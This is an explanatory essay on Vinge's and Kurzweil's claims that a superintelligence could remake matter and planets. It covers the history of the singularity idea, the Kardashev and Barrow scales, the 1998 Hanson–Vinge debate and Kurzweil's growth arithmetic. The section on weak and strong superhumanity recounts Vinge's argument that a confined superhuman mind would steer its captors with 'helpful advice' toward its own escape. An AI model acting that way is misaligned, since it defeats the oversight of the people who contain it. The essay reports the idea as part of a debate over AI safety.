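# Vinge's and Kurzweil's claims that a superintelligence could remake matter, planets and the universe

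## What the singularity writers claim about matter

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology produces minds greater than human ones, and change becomes so fast or so strange that past experience is no longer a guide. Most writing about it concerns whether such minds can exist, when they might arrive and what would happen to people. A smaller part concerns what they could do with matter. Some writers hold that a superintelligence, meaning a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, could build everyday objects with each atom in a chosen place, take planets apart for raw material, and turn much of the solar system into computers. Physicists and engineers can help assess these claims, because they are about chemistry, energy and engineering as much as about intelligence.

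### Where the idea came from

The word "singularity" entered the subject through a memorial article, *John von Neumann* (1958), by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who had been von Neumann's friend for 25 years. Ulam recalled a conversation with him about accelerating technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The recollection takes up one sentence of a long memoir, and Ulam gives no date for the conversation and mentions no thinking machines. Von Neumann's own published worry was more practical. In *Can We Survive Technology?*, his 1955 essay for Fortune, he wrote that the environment for technological progress had become "both undersized and underorganized".

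The singularity writers took their idea of the machine from the mathematician I. J. Good. In a 1965 paper, Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. His abstract begins by asserting that human survival depends on building one early. Good's argument is about machines designing more intelligent machines, and it contains no step in which a machine rearranges the physical world.

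Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, published what his bibliography calls his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. He gave a fuller account in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. The essay defines the singularity as the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which "our models must be discarded" and prediction fails.

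Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, uses "singularity" differently, to mean a period of very fast change around 2045 in which people merge with their machines. He has set out this view in three books, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). The publisher of the third traces his forecast of human-level machine intelligence by 2029 to the first two. *The Singularity Is Near* divides history into six epochs. The fifth is the merger of human technology with human intelligence, and the sixth is titled "The Universe Wakes Up". In an interview with Big Think, Kurzweil described the sixth as the stage when "we go out into the rest of the universe".

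Writers mean different things by "singularity", so readers have to check which meaning a writer intends. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity". Even if he was right about the state of AI, his remark is not evidence about whether anyone could take a planet apart.

### Five claims

The claims about what would follow from superhuman intelligence form a rough order, from the modest to the extreme.

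1. Minds beyond ours are possible. One of Vinge's cases is a mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers. It would get through a year of thought in about half a minute.
2. Such minds could build on a large scale to atomic specification. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed "assemblers", molecular machines that would put atoms or small molecules where a design requires them and could also build copies of themselves. Enough of them, working together, might produce an aircraft wing with hardly an atom out of place. The name for manufacturing of this kind is molecular nanotechnology.
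3. They could remake planets. The standard example is to dismantle Mercury and build from it a Dyson swarm, a very large number of orbiting collectors that together capture much of the Sun's light. The name honours the physicist Freeman Dyson.
4. They could turn matter into computers across the solar system and beyond. Writers on the subject call the ideal material computronium: matter arranged to compute as well as that amount of matter can. A planet that now does nothing but orbit would become, in this picture, a great many thinking machines.
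5. They could acquire abilities beyond known physics, such as travel faster than light.

Good's argument depends only on the claim about minds, and Vinge claims little more. He credits Drexler with "spectacular insight" into how far technology may go, and he expects developments that people had placed a million years off to happen within a century, but he does not say which. In a remark to the writer Kevin Kelly, which Elon University reproduces, Vinge called his own vision "very narrow". He said that if people make machines as smart as humans, it is a small leap to smarter ones, and things are unknowable after that. This view makes it hard to forecast that Mercury will be dismantled, since that would require knowing what happens after the singularity.

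Drexler argues that it is possible to build things atom by atom. Other writers argue that a superintelligence could remake planets and build computers the size of stars. They start from the known laws of physics and give the superintelligence no special powers. Kurzweil, who goes furthest, accepts all of this and has speculated that wormholes might let intelligence spread through the universe faster than the speed of light would otherwise allow.

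Each claim requires more than the one before. A superhuman mathematician could run on ordinary chips in an ordinary building. Building things atom by atom requires a clever designer, chemical reactions that work when a machine forces them, and tools that can carry out enormous numbers of these reactions with few mistakes. Taking a planet apart requires an energy supply and a transport system that chemistry alone can't provide. Filling the solar system with computers adds the problems of powering them, cooling them and passing messages between them. For the last claim to be true, present physics would have to be wrong or incomplete in a way that happens to allow it. A later claim doesn't necessarily depend on the earlier ones, because a patient civilization might in principle quarry Mercury with large, crude machines and never place a single atom.

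Evidence for one claim on this list is therefore not evidence for the claims above it. An AI system that proves a hard theorem gives some support to the claim about minds but none to the claim about assemblers. When physicists at IBM positioned single atoms on a surface in 1990, they made atomic building a little more credible, but not the remaking of planets. Much of the literature's persuasive force comes from moving up the list without a pause, so that readers who have come to trust a writer about computers also trust that writer about the solar system.

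### Four questions

Each of the five claims raises separate questions about whether physics permits it, whether anyone can engineer it, whether anyone would choose to do it, and when. The answers can differ even for familiar technology. Physics permits supersonic passenger flight, and engineers built Concorde, but airlines stopped flying it in 2003. A forecaster in 1970 who extrapolated the speed of airliners would have been wrong about the next half-century, even with a correct understanding of aerodynamics.

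Vinge's essay treats whether the Singularity is possible and whether it will happen as one question: "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He argues that every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantage that a law against it only ensures that somebody else makes it first. This is a serious argument about what people will choose, but it concerns automation, where rivals gain from each small step. The essay does not discuss whether similar pressure would drive anyone to dismantle a planet. Vinge bases his date on different evidence, the steady improvement of computer hardware, from which he concluded that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

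The predicted dates are the easiest part of these claims to get wrong, and a missed date reveals the least about whether the rest is true. Vinge quotes Good, who thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, which counts against Good's timing but not against his argument about self-improving designers. Conversely, a calculation that physics permits a computer the size of a planet sets an upper limit on what anyone could do, but it doesn't show whether that limit can be reached or how long reaching it would take.

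### Powers of ten, doubling, energy and power

The numbers in this subject are too large for ordinary notation, so they appear here as powers of ten. 10³ is a thousand, 10²⁶ is a one followed by 26 zeros, and 10⁻¹⁰ metres, roughly the width of an atom, is one ten-billionth of a metre. Adding one to the exponent multiplies the number by ten, so 10²⁶ is ten billion times 10¹⁶, even though the two look similar on the page.

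Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in each equal period, and the simplest way to describe it is by the time the quantity takes to double. Ten doublings multiply it by about a thousand. Drexler's machines have to copy themselves because one machine working alone would be too slow. A gram of carbon holds about 5 × 10²² atoms, so a single device that placed one atom per second would need more than 10¹⁵ years to assemble it, about a hundred thousand times the age of the universe. If the device and all its copies could copy themselves, 76 doublings would produce more devices than there are atoms in the gram. The doubling continues only while material and energy last.

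Small changes in doubling time have large effects on growth. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (Gurses, 2026) cites measurements showing that the number of computations a machine performs per joule doubled every 1.57 years between 1946 and 2009, but that the doubling time has lengthened to about 2.6 years since 2000. Over a decade, the faster rate gives an 83-fold gain and the slower one about 14-fold.

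Physicists measure amounts of energy in joules, and lifting an apple by a metre takes about one joule. Power is the rate at which someone uses energy, and one watt is one joule per second. The distinction matters for planets because a job that needs a fixed amount of energy may take a week or a million years, depending on the power available.

### Where humanity stands

In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev sorted civilizations by the power they command. His Type I was near the level of Earth at the time, Type II commands the output of its star, and Type III commands energy on the scale of its galaxy. The astronomer Carl Sagan later spaced the types evenly, at 10¹⁶, 10²⁶ and 10³⁶ watts, which gives a continuous index:

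K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

P is power in watts, and log₁₀ P is the exponent when P is written as a power of ten. The world's energy supply in 2025 was 600.3 × 10¹⁸ joules, which averages 1.9 × 10¹³ watts over a year. Gurses calculates that this puts humanity at K = 0.73.

Humanity's distance from Type I depends on the definition. By Sagan's, humanity would need about 500 times its present power. A popular reading sets Type I at the sunlight that falls on a planet. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts, so humanity would need about 6,000 times its present power. By Kardashev's own figure of 4 × 10¹² watts, humanity passed Type I some time ago. Type II, the level a full Dyson swarm would supply, is less ambiguous and is about five trillion times present consumption.

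K has risen by roughly 0.001 a year since 1950, which means power use has doubled about every thirty years. At that pace, humanity would reach Sagan's Type I in more than 250 years and Type II in about 1,250. Anyone who expects a Dyson swarm sooner is predicting that energy use will grow much faster than it has since 1950, regardless of how fast computing has grown.

The cosmologist John Barrow proposed a scale that ranks civilizations by the smallest thing they can manipulate. Gurses applies a stricter test and counts a level as reached when people can put an object of that kind into a state they specified in advance.

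| Level | Object | Barrow on humanity | Gurses on humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-minus | Things of our own size | Long held | Held |
| II-minus | Genes | Held in several respects | Held, through recombinant DNA |
| III-minus | Molecules and bonds | Some abilities | Held, through step-by-step synthesis |
| IV-minus | Atoms | Only just entered | Held in the laboratory since 1990 |
| V-minus | Atomic nuclei | Struggling to maintain | Held in the laboratory, through single nuclear spins |
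| VI-minus | Elementary particles | Not yet | Held in the laboratory, through single electron spins |
| Ω-minus | Space and time | No assessment cited | No operation identified |

The test is stricter, but it gives a more generous result at the bottom of the table because setting the spin of one electron counts as control of elementary particles. Barrow had in mind something closer to engineering with them. Milan Ćirković, an astronomer who reviewed both scales, put humanity only at about II-minus. A Barrow level depends heavily on what one agrees to count, unlike the K figure, which is a measurement. The Barrow scale also doesn't account for quantity, so moving one atom in a laboratory and building a bridge atom by atom both belong to IV-minus. Kurzweil's and Drexler's second shared claim concerns the latter kind of work, large-scale building to atomic specification.

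Gurses's September 2026 preprint combines the two scales by counting control operations, each of which sets a two-valued property of matter, such as whether a switch is on or off, to a chosen value. The number a civilization can perform per second is its power divided by the energy each operation uses. Gurses adds an efficiency index, B, to K. B is zero when an operation uses the minimum energy that physics allows for resetting a random bit at the temperature of present-day space. Today's chip logic has a B of −0.78. If humanity used its entire energy supply to run such logic, it could perform 1.3 × 10²⁸ switching events per second, for a combined score of −0.05.

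Nearly all the recent gain came from efficiency. Between ENIAC, a room-sized computer of the 1940s, and the supercomputer El Capitan, the energy per operation fell by a factor of about 10¹³, while humanity's power use rose sixfold. Barrow had noted that manipulation on smaller scales tends to be cheaper. Gurses finds that the minimum energy needed to reset a random bit is the same at every level for which an operation is known, so learning to handle smaller things does not lower that minimum. It has helped engineers get closer to the minimum, but today's logic still uses more than 100,000 times as much energy, even when the minimum is calculated at room temperature.

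The larger claims also depend on the smaller ones. Robert Bradbury's "Matrioshka brain", a set of nested computing shells around a star, would perform 10⁴² operations per second. He reached that figure by dividing the power of a Type II civilization, 10²⁶ watts, by 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation. The second number is the energy used by a computer made of sliding molecular rods, which Drexler designed on paper and nobody has built.

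## Vinge's view that the future after superintelligence cannot be foreseen

Vinge claimed that what happens after the singularity is unknowable. If he was right, nobody today can say whether a superintelligence will take Mercury apart.

### The argument of the 1993 essay

Vinge described four ways technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network might wake up, together with its users. A person and a computer might become so closely connected that the pair counts as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge treated the number of routes as a reason for confidence, since only one has to work. He thought that enhancing people, which he called intelligence amplification, was probably easier than building a mind from nothing. Even in 1993, he wrote, a person with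 a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test.

Vinge then compares human thought with evolution. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests each change by whether the creatures that have it survive. People can test an action in their heads. For example, someone can imagine wading across a flooded river and decide against it. Vinge estimates that this ability lets people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. He argues that machines running such "what if" simulations at much higher speeds would leave people as far behind as people have left the animals.

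Vinge adopts Good's idea of an intelligence explosion and adds that each round would take less time than the one before. He thinks Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequence, which is that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Because minds unlike any in history would then drive events, he concludes that people's existing models would fail.

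The comparison with natural selection supports a claim about speed better than one about incomprehensibility. Human thought did work faster than evolution, but other animals had never made forecasts, so their experience can't show that forecasting would fail. When Vinge asks what happens a month or two after the singularity, or a day or two, he acknowledges that he has "only analogies to point to".

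### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge makes his main distinction in an argument with Drexler about safety. Drexler thought that people could confine a superhuman machine, or bind it with rules, and examine its results before using them. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being a prisoner in a house, held by captors who think a million times more slowly. Within a few years of their own time, the prisoner would surely find some "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom.

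Vinge calls a mind that is human-like but faster "weakly superhuman", and he guesses that it would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. If it ran a million times faster than a human mind, three weeks would give it more than 57,000 years of thought. Elsewhere in the essay he writes that a mind that never grows would, after a few thousand years, look more like a repeating tape loop than a person. At the same speed, a weakly superhuman mind would reach that age in a day or two.

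Vinge argues that strong superhumanity is more than speed. He asks whether a dog's mind run very fast would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life, and he plainly thinks it would not, unless somebody cleverly rewired it first. He admits that a strongly superhuman mind is hard to describe, but he expects it to communicate far faster than speech, copy and merge pieces of itself, and grow or shrink to fit the problem. He adds that most speculation assumes weak superhumanity, and that the best guesses come from thinking about the strong kind.

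Anyone forecasting what a superintelligence would do with matter has to decide whether they mean a weakly or a strongly superhuman mind. A weakly superhuman mind is fairly easy to reason about, because one can ask what good human engineers would do with tens of thousands of years to think. A Dyson swarm is a reasonable answer, since human engineers have already thought of it. The projects people have thought of may be a poor guide to what a strongly superhuman mind would do, just as a dog guessing what humans would do with a forest might think of sticks and squirrels but never of paper.

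### What Vinge says about matter

Besides the praise for Drexler and the unnamed developments once placed a million years off, the 1993 essay contains only a few remarks about the physical world. Vinge mentions nanotechnology only to pass on Drexler's grim thought that governments with it might decide they no longer need citizens. In a passage about science-fiction writers, he says that even interplanetary empires now seem to belong to the era after humans. He is placing such empires beyond what he can describe, not predicting them. He goes furthest in a clause about immortality, or at least a lifetime "as long as we can make the universe survive", where he cites work by Dyson and by Barrow and the physicist Frank Tipler. The essay contains no energy budget, machine design or plan for remaking a planet.

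Vinge said slightly more in 1998, when he replied to commentaries on his idea. He agreed with the philosopher Nick Bostrom that nanotechnology without superintelligence would not bring about a singularity, because the design problems would become so complex that progress would level off. He also suggested that superintelligences might prefer to live on the surface of a neutron star, where higher data rates are possible, and leave people's part of the universe alone.

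In his boldest remark in the replies, Vinge recalled having claimed, or perhaps having given the claim to a fictional character, that after the singularity any goal would be attainable if humans could state it and objectively measure success. That would cover dismantling Mercury, since success could be checked with a telescope. But Vinge was conceding a point to the physicist Michael Nielsen, who had given good examples of clear goals that nobody could attain. Known physics provides several examples where intelligence doesn't help. Relativity gives strong reasons to think that no signal can outrun light, and quantum mechanics forbids a machine that copies an unknown quantum state.

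### The 1998 exchange

The fullest debate about whether the future after superintelligence would be incomprehensible took place in September 1998. The economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and Vinge answered the 13 who did (Hanson, 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) then argued with him for two weeks on the Extropians email list, a forum for people who hoped to use technology to overcome human limits. Vinge noticed that most of his past critics had doubted that a machine could equal a human mind, while this group was mostly willing to accept such machines but doubted that their successors would be unknowable.

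Hal Finney, a regular on the list, examined the popular comparison between people facing posthumans and insects facing people. He wrote that insects probably understand nothing, but their instincts amount to a rough model of the world that covers humans well enough for an insect's purposes. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people, some of whom are trying to catch them. Lice and cockroaches have long thrived alongside humans. Finney concluded that people might correctly predict a few simple things about posthumans without coming close to understanding their thoughts.

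Finney suggested Hanson's reasoning from selection and evolution as an example of such a prediction. If many posthumans compete, those that gather resources and multiply will come to outnumber those that don't, and an observer could predict this without knowing what any of them think.

Hanson also attacked the comparison with animals, arguing that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in general terms, though perhaps slowly. On this view, the important threshold is the ability to think abstractly, which people have and goldfish don't. He complained that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block that kept clever people from thinking past a certain point.

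Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against this. His intuition still favoured the strong claim that superhumans would be unknowable, but he was ready to defend a milder one, that progress in their world would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress. He had also come to find plausible a more level-headed picture, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman is no deeper than a person but is supported by an enormous unconscious system that gives it extraordinarily good intuition. People could imagine such a creature fairly well, because much of their own thinking is also unconscious.

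This was a substantial retreat, and Hanson (1998) treated it as one in *Singularity*. He accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable" and said the real disagreement was about time. Hanson wrote that most thoughtful people would grant that descendants who kept improving their technology for a billion years might do things nobody can now envision. Vinge suggested that much the same change would take a few years. A person can therefore agree with Vinge that the far future is hard to imagine and still expect 2100 to look fairly ordinary.

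Hanson read Vinge as claiming that the rate of progress rises with the speed of the processors doing the thinking. Hanson objected that human progress accelerated greatly over a hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and that processors became far faster in the twentieth century without much increase in the rate of progress. Finney answered that computers might still have been too small a share of the world's thinking to matter. Hanson replied that even if computers came to dominate the economy, that suggested a doubling about every two years, which might not be fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

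Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, had offered a faster model. Suppose that researchers as intelligent as humans take two years to double the speed of computers, and that the researchers are themselves computers. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After four years the model gives infinite speed, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. Hanson objected that doubling times had not shortened in proportion to the number of people working on computer hardware, as the model seemed to require. Yudkowsky agreed that the scenario was not plausible and said he had meant it only to illustrate positive feedback. He still expected the singularity to follow within an hour to a year once someone built a mind with superhuman scientific ability. Vinge, who had never claimed that anything becomes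 infinite, chose the word "singularity" by analogy with physics, where it marks a place at which a simple model fails and a more complicated description has to replace it.

Another participant, Michael Lorrey, proposed "horizon" as a better word. He argued that people would see further ahead as they enhanced their own intelligence, so the incomprehensible part of the future would keep receding. Vinge agreed that someone who became greater than human would see it this way, but he kept his own word because he expected a change as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. He pointed out that an embryo grows into a child without a break, yet "horizon" seems too mild a word for that change. His claim is therefore about people as they are now, and a person who changed along with the machines might understand a great deal.

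Damien Sullivan argued instead that the singularity had already happened, because companies produce things too complex for any one mind to grasp. He had heard, for example, that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747. But people can know some of the limits of a thing they don't understand. A passenger who understands almost nothing about a 747 can still be certain that it won't fly to the Moon.

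The discussion ended without agreement. Hanson had wanted a precise claim to test, but he decided that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" only that big changes would follow superhuman minds. He complained that Vinge would not elaborate on or defend his opinions about speed and timing, which Hanson considered the dramatic part.

### Deutsch's argument that understanding has no ceiling

The physicist David Deutsch goes further than Hanson. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that strongly superhuman minds are impossible. Any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can run, given enough time and memory, so a laptop and a supercomputer differ only in speed and storage. Deutsch holds that people are universal in a similar way. They can create explanations, and with enough time and memory a person could grasp any explanation that another kind of mind could. People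 can also extend their time and memory with tools such as pencil and paper. If Deutsch is right, only weak superhumanity is possible, and the dog is a bad analogy because dogs do not create explanations.

The step from computing to understanding is doubtful. A person with a pencil can carry out every instruction in a chess program without learning why its moves are good. Deutsch could reply that nothing prevents the person from looking for the reason and finding it, but looking takes time. Someone carrying out one instruction per second, without sleeping, would need almost 32 years to complete a billion, which an ordinary processor can do in about a second. People might eventually be able to understand everything a superintelligence had done and still have no idea what it would do next week.

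Deutsch also thinks the future is unforeseeable. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he argues that nobody can predict the content of knowledge that does not yet exist, because predicting a discovery in full would amount to making it. Physicists in 1900, for example, could not have forecast nuclear power stations. On this view, Vinge is right that prediction fails, but the same limit existed long before computers.

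### Unknown aims and known limits

It is contradictory to claim that nothing about the world after superintelligence can be foreseen and also to predict that planets will be turned into computers, or "computronium". Vinge avoids the contradiction by making no such prediction. Writers who do make it can avoid the contradiction only by specifying more exactly what can't be foreseen.

In chess, for example, a beginner can't predict a strong program's moves. The beginner can predict that the program will win, because its programmers built it to win. The beginner can also predict that each of the program's bishops will stay on squares of one colour, because the rules require this of every player.

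A superintelligence's methods would be hard to guess in advance, like the program's moves. If people knew its aims, they might still predict the outcome, as the beginner does, but nobody knows what a future superintelligence would want. Physical limits correspond to the rules of the game. The minimum energy needed to lift Mercury's material away from the planet depends on the planet's mass and size, however intelligent the builder is.

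People can already gather the evidence about physics and engineering needed to judge whether a superintelligence could dismantle Mercury. Predicting that it will do so also requires evidence about its aims, and Vinge's argument is strong on that point. His argument is equally strong against the confident prediction that a superintelligence would leave the planets alone.

The physicist Gregory Benford argued that some resistance always gets in the way of a runaway. Vinge replied that some barriers people regard as immutable may be misconceptions. That is possible, but new physics can also add barriers. Einstein's theory, for example, introduced a maximum speed that Newton's laws didn't have. Known physics is the best available guide to what a superintelligence could do, but it may be wrong.

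Hanson's argument from selection is meant to predict what superintelligences will do without knowing their aims. If it works, we can predict that minds which gather matter and energy will end up controlling most of both, whatever they want them for. But selection requires competitors that differ and enough time for some to outgrow the rest. A superintelligence with no rivals would not face this pressure, and might never expand beyond a single building.

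### The dates, and a future without the singularity

Vinge still thought his window of 2005 to 2030 was reasonable ten years after naming it, according to comments printed in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013). As of October 2026, a little over four years of that window remain.

Vinge was less certain than his reputation suggests. On 15 September 1998 he ranked the possibilities for the Extropians mailing list. He put a "very hard takeoff" first, an extremely fast transition spread across many small connected systems. By his 2003 definition, even an ordinary hard takeoff takes only a few hundred hours, while a soft one takes decades or perhaps more than a century. He ranked no singularity at all second, because people might never learn to manage the complexity of large software. Intelligence amplification tied for third with "Metaman", a picture of humanity and its machines as one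 global organism, which he expected to develop gently.

By 2003 he regarded the software problem as the strongest argument against the singularity. He illustrated it with a half-joking law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", in which the best possible effectiveness of software, E, grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware, H:

E = k log H

Here k is a constant. If this law were true, each doubling of the hardware would add the same amount to E, and going from a thousand units of hardware to a million would only double E. Vinge did not claim that the law is true, and he admitted that he had no measure of effectiveness. But it shows how decades of exponential growth in hardware could produce only steady, unspectacular growth in what computers can do.

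Vinge also named signs to watch for. In 1993 he wrote that if the singularity was not going to happen, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s. Computations per joule have taken longer to double since 2000, according to figures Gurses cites, but they have not levelled off. In 1998 Vinge wrote that a move from conventional software engineering towards less predictable, more biological methods would be a striking sign that the singularity was coming. Engineers now train neural networks on data instead of programming their behaviour line by line, which is close to what he described.

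Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, presented the singularity as one scenario among several. In another, hardware and software reach an equilibrium, and programmers spend their time either digging through old code or reinventing it. In February 2007 he devoted a whole talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), to the alternative. His audience was the Long Now Foundation, which encourages people to think in terms of thousands of years. He still held his strong view after 1998, and began the talk by restating it. He wrote that events after the singularity are "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm", and that this makes long-term thinking impractical for anyone who expects a singularity.

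He then set that future aside. The Long Now Foundation's *what if the singularity does not happen* (2007) describes the talk as exploring "a human-scaled world with long time horizons", and in such a world Vinge was willing to talk about space. Critics of space settlement say that the solar system has nowhere suitable for people to live and that the stars are too far away. "In the long now," he answered, "the stars are not too far" (quoted in Long Now Foundation, 2007). He could say this because he was imagining people with ordinary human aims and thousands of years for the journey.

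## Kurzweil's view that exponential growth ends in an intelligent universe

Unlike Vinge, who declined to describe what a superintelligence would do with the solar system, Kurzweil describes it and gives dates. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he grants that the singularity is hard to see past, but he thinks people can still reason in general terms about what lies beyond it, much as physicists reason about the inside of a black hole without having been there. He bases his forecast on measured trends in technology, so readers can check much of it.

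### Six epochs

Kurzweil treats the history of the universe as a history of information. In each epoch, a new way of storing and processing information appears, and the next epoch builds on it.

1. Physics and chemistry. Atoms formed a few hundred thousand years after the Big Bang, and their structures hold information. Carbon matters most because it can form four bonds, which allows very complicated molecules.
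2. Biology. Some molecules began to copy themselves, and DNA came to store the instructions for whole organisms.
3. Brains. Animals evolved nervous systems that recognise patterns. Humans went further and could model the world in their heads.
4. Technology. People built devices that store and process information outside the body. Kurzweil places humanity here at present.
5. The merger of human technology with human intelligence. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil expects this epoch to begin when a machine passes the Turing test, in which judges converse by text with a machine and with people and can't tell which is which.
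6. The universe wakes up. Intelligence spreads out from Earth and reorganises the matter and energy it meets, so that they compute as well as physics allows.

When Kurzweil says the universe "wakes up", he means a physical process. The interviewer in What Is Enlightenment?'s *The technology of universal intelligence* (2003) asked whether he meant that people would use technology to put their own intelligence into unintelligent matter, and he replied, "Exactly." He doesn't think the universe is intelligent now, and he complains that cosmologists who ask whether it will expand for ever or collapse never consider that a civilization might decide the outcome.

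Kurzweil gives a small example in *The Intelligent Universe* (2002), a talk published on the website Edge. He predicted that people would see the next big asteroid heading for Earth and deal with it. The asteroid would still obey the law of gravity, but its path would depend on what people chose. NASA gave this prediction some support in 2022, when it crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid about 160 metres across and measurably changed its orbit. This was on a far smaller scale than the sixth epoch, which involves galaxies.

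### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil calls his main thesis the law of accelerating returns. He bases it on feedback, in which people use each generation of a technology to design the next. Engineers designed the first computers with pencil and paper and built them with screwdrivers. By 2002, designers chose the main parameters of a new computer, and software worked out a dozen levels of detail beneath them. Investors create a second feedback loop by putting more money into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective.

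The first loop alone would give exponential growth, with a constant doubling time. Kurzweil thinks the two loops together make the doubling time shrink, which he calls double exponential growth. He said in his 2002 talk that the amount of computing a dollar buys took three years to double at the beginning of the twentieth century, two years in the middle, and less than one year by then.

The Human Genome Project is his best example of how badly people misjudge such growth. In 1990, biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome, and many thought the goal of finishing within 15 years was hopeless. At that pace, the work would have taken 10,000 years. But if the pace doubles every year, the whole genome takes less than 14 years, and the project did finish on time.

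Kurzweil then extends the claim from information technology to technical change in general. He holds that the rate at which new basic approaches replace old ones doubles every decade. The twenty-first century should therefore contain about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000, or a thousand times as much as the twentieth. One can reproduce his total by assuming that each decade runs from start to finish at the rate it reaches by its end:

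10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

If the rate climbs smoothly instead, the century contains about 14,800 years of progress. This makes little difference to the general picture, but it changes individual forecasts. A Nobel laureate once told Kurzweil that self-replicating machines built molecule by molecule were a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed that they needed a century of work at the current rate, but concluded that they would take only 25 calendar years and arrive in the late 2020s. With smooth growth, 25 years contain about 67 years of progress, and a century of progress takes 30 years.

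A more serious difficulty is that nobody can independently measure a year of progress. Kurzweil acknowledged in the talk that the rate of progress is harder to measure than the price of computing. His claims about progress and computing therefore need separate evidence, and his evidence for computing is much stronger.

He also says that humanity is reaching the "knee" of the curve, where growth suddenly becomes steep. In 2005 he placed the knee in the present, and in 2024 he wrote that the steep part had begun in the early 2020s. But an exponential curve has no knee. It grows by the same percentage in every period, and where it seems to turn upward depends on the scale of the axes. Someone plotting the same curve in 1950 or 2100 could draw the bend just as convincingly at their own date.

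### Growing in, then growing out

Kurzweil says intelligence can grow "in", by computing with smaller and smaller pieces of matter, or "out", by using more matter. Chipmakers already do both, since they shrink transistors and make more chips each year.

He expected the inward route to lead from flat silicon chips to three-dimensional molecular circuits, and then to engineering at scales of 10⁻¹² and 10⁻¹⁵ metres, hundreds to hundreds of thousands of times smaller than an atom. He thought this last step would be a barrier, so growth would increasingly have to go outward. In the version he gave in *The Intelligent Universe*, intelligence fills the Earth and the solar system sometime in the twenty-second century and then expands into the rest of the universe.

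Kurzweil explains the motive for this expansion only briefly, saying that wanting ever-greater horizons is "the nature of intelligence and evolution". This is a claim about what future minds would choose, and a graph of computer prices can't support it. Kurzweil has a partial reason for confidence that Vinge lacked, because he expects the future minds to be people who have merged with their machines and assumes that they will keep the human habit of exploring. That reason no longer applies if the machines develop separately from people.

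Kurzweil keeps most of this in his 2024 book. He still expects human-level machines by 2029 and the singularity in 2045, and he now defines the sixth epoch as the conversion of ordinary matter into computronium. He told the Guardian in June 2024 that he still expects nanobots, robots of roughly molecular size, to enter the brain through its capillaries. They would connect the upper layers of the brain to computers elsewhere, which he expects to happen in the 2030s.

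Kurzweil has lowered one of his estimates. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as predicting that people will multiply their effective intelligence "a billion fold" by 2045. In the 2024 book, he predicts a gain of "many millions-fold" by that date.

### The figures and the 300-year calculation

Kurzweil measures computing capacity in calculations per second, or cps. His main figures span more than seventy powers of ten.

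| Computer | Capacity in cps | Date |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ | Present |
| All human brains together | 10²⁶ | Present, and roughly fixed |
| A one-kilogram "cold" computer | 10⁴² | A limit, with no date |
| Human and machine civilization | 10⁶⁰ | 2099 |
| The universe | About 10⁹⁰ | Depends on the speed of light |

A "cold" computer, unlike the most extreme theoretical designs, doesn't run at the temperature of a nuclear explosion. By Kurzweil's figures, a one-kilogram cold computer could do ten thousand trillion times as much computation as all human brains combined. Whether any matter could do this is a question for physics, and so is the figure for 2099.

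In 2002, Kurzweil estimated that all the world's machines had millions of times less capacity than its brains, or about 10²⁰ cps, and that machine capacity was growing at least a thousandfold per decade, which is one doubling a year. At that rate, machines would reach about 10⁴⁹ cps by 2099. His figure is a hundred billion times higher, so it requires the doubling time to keep shrinking for the rest of the century.

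His most ambitious calculation comes near the end of *The Intelligent Universe*. A thousandfold gain per decade, continued for 30 decades, multiplies capacity by

(10³)³⁰ = 10⁹⁰

The physicist Seth Lloyd had estimated that the matter in the universe represents about 10⁹⁰ bits of information. Kurzweil concluded that within 300 years "we would saturate the whole universe with our intelligence".

The two numbers match, but the first is a growth factor with no unit and the second is an amount of information. Comparing them requires multiplying the factor by a starting capacity. Starting from 10²⁰ cps, 30 decades of such growth would give 10¹¹⁰ cps, which is 10²⁰ times Kurzweil's own limit for the universe. On his assumptions, machines would reach 10⁹⁰ cps after only about 233 years. Correcting the mistake therefore makes his forecast more dramatic, which is a reason to look harder at the assumptions.

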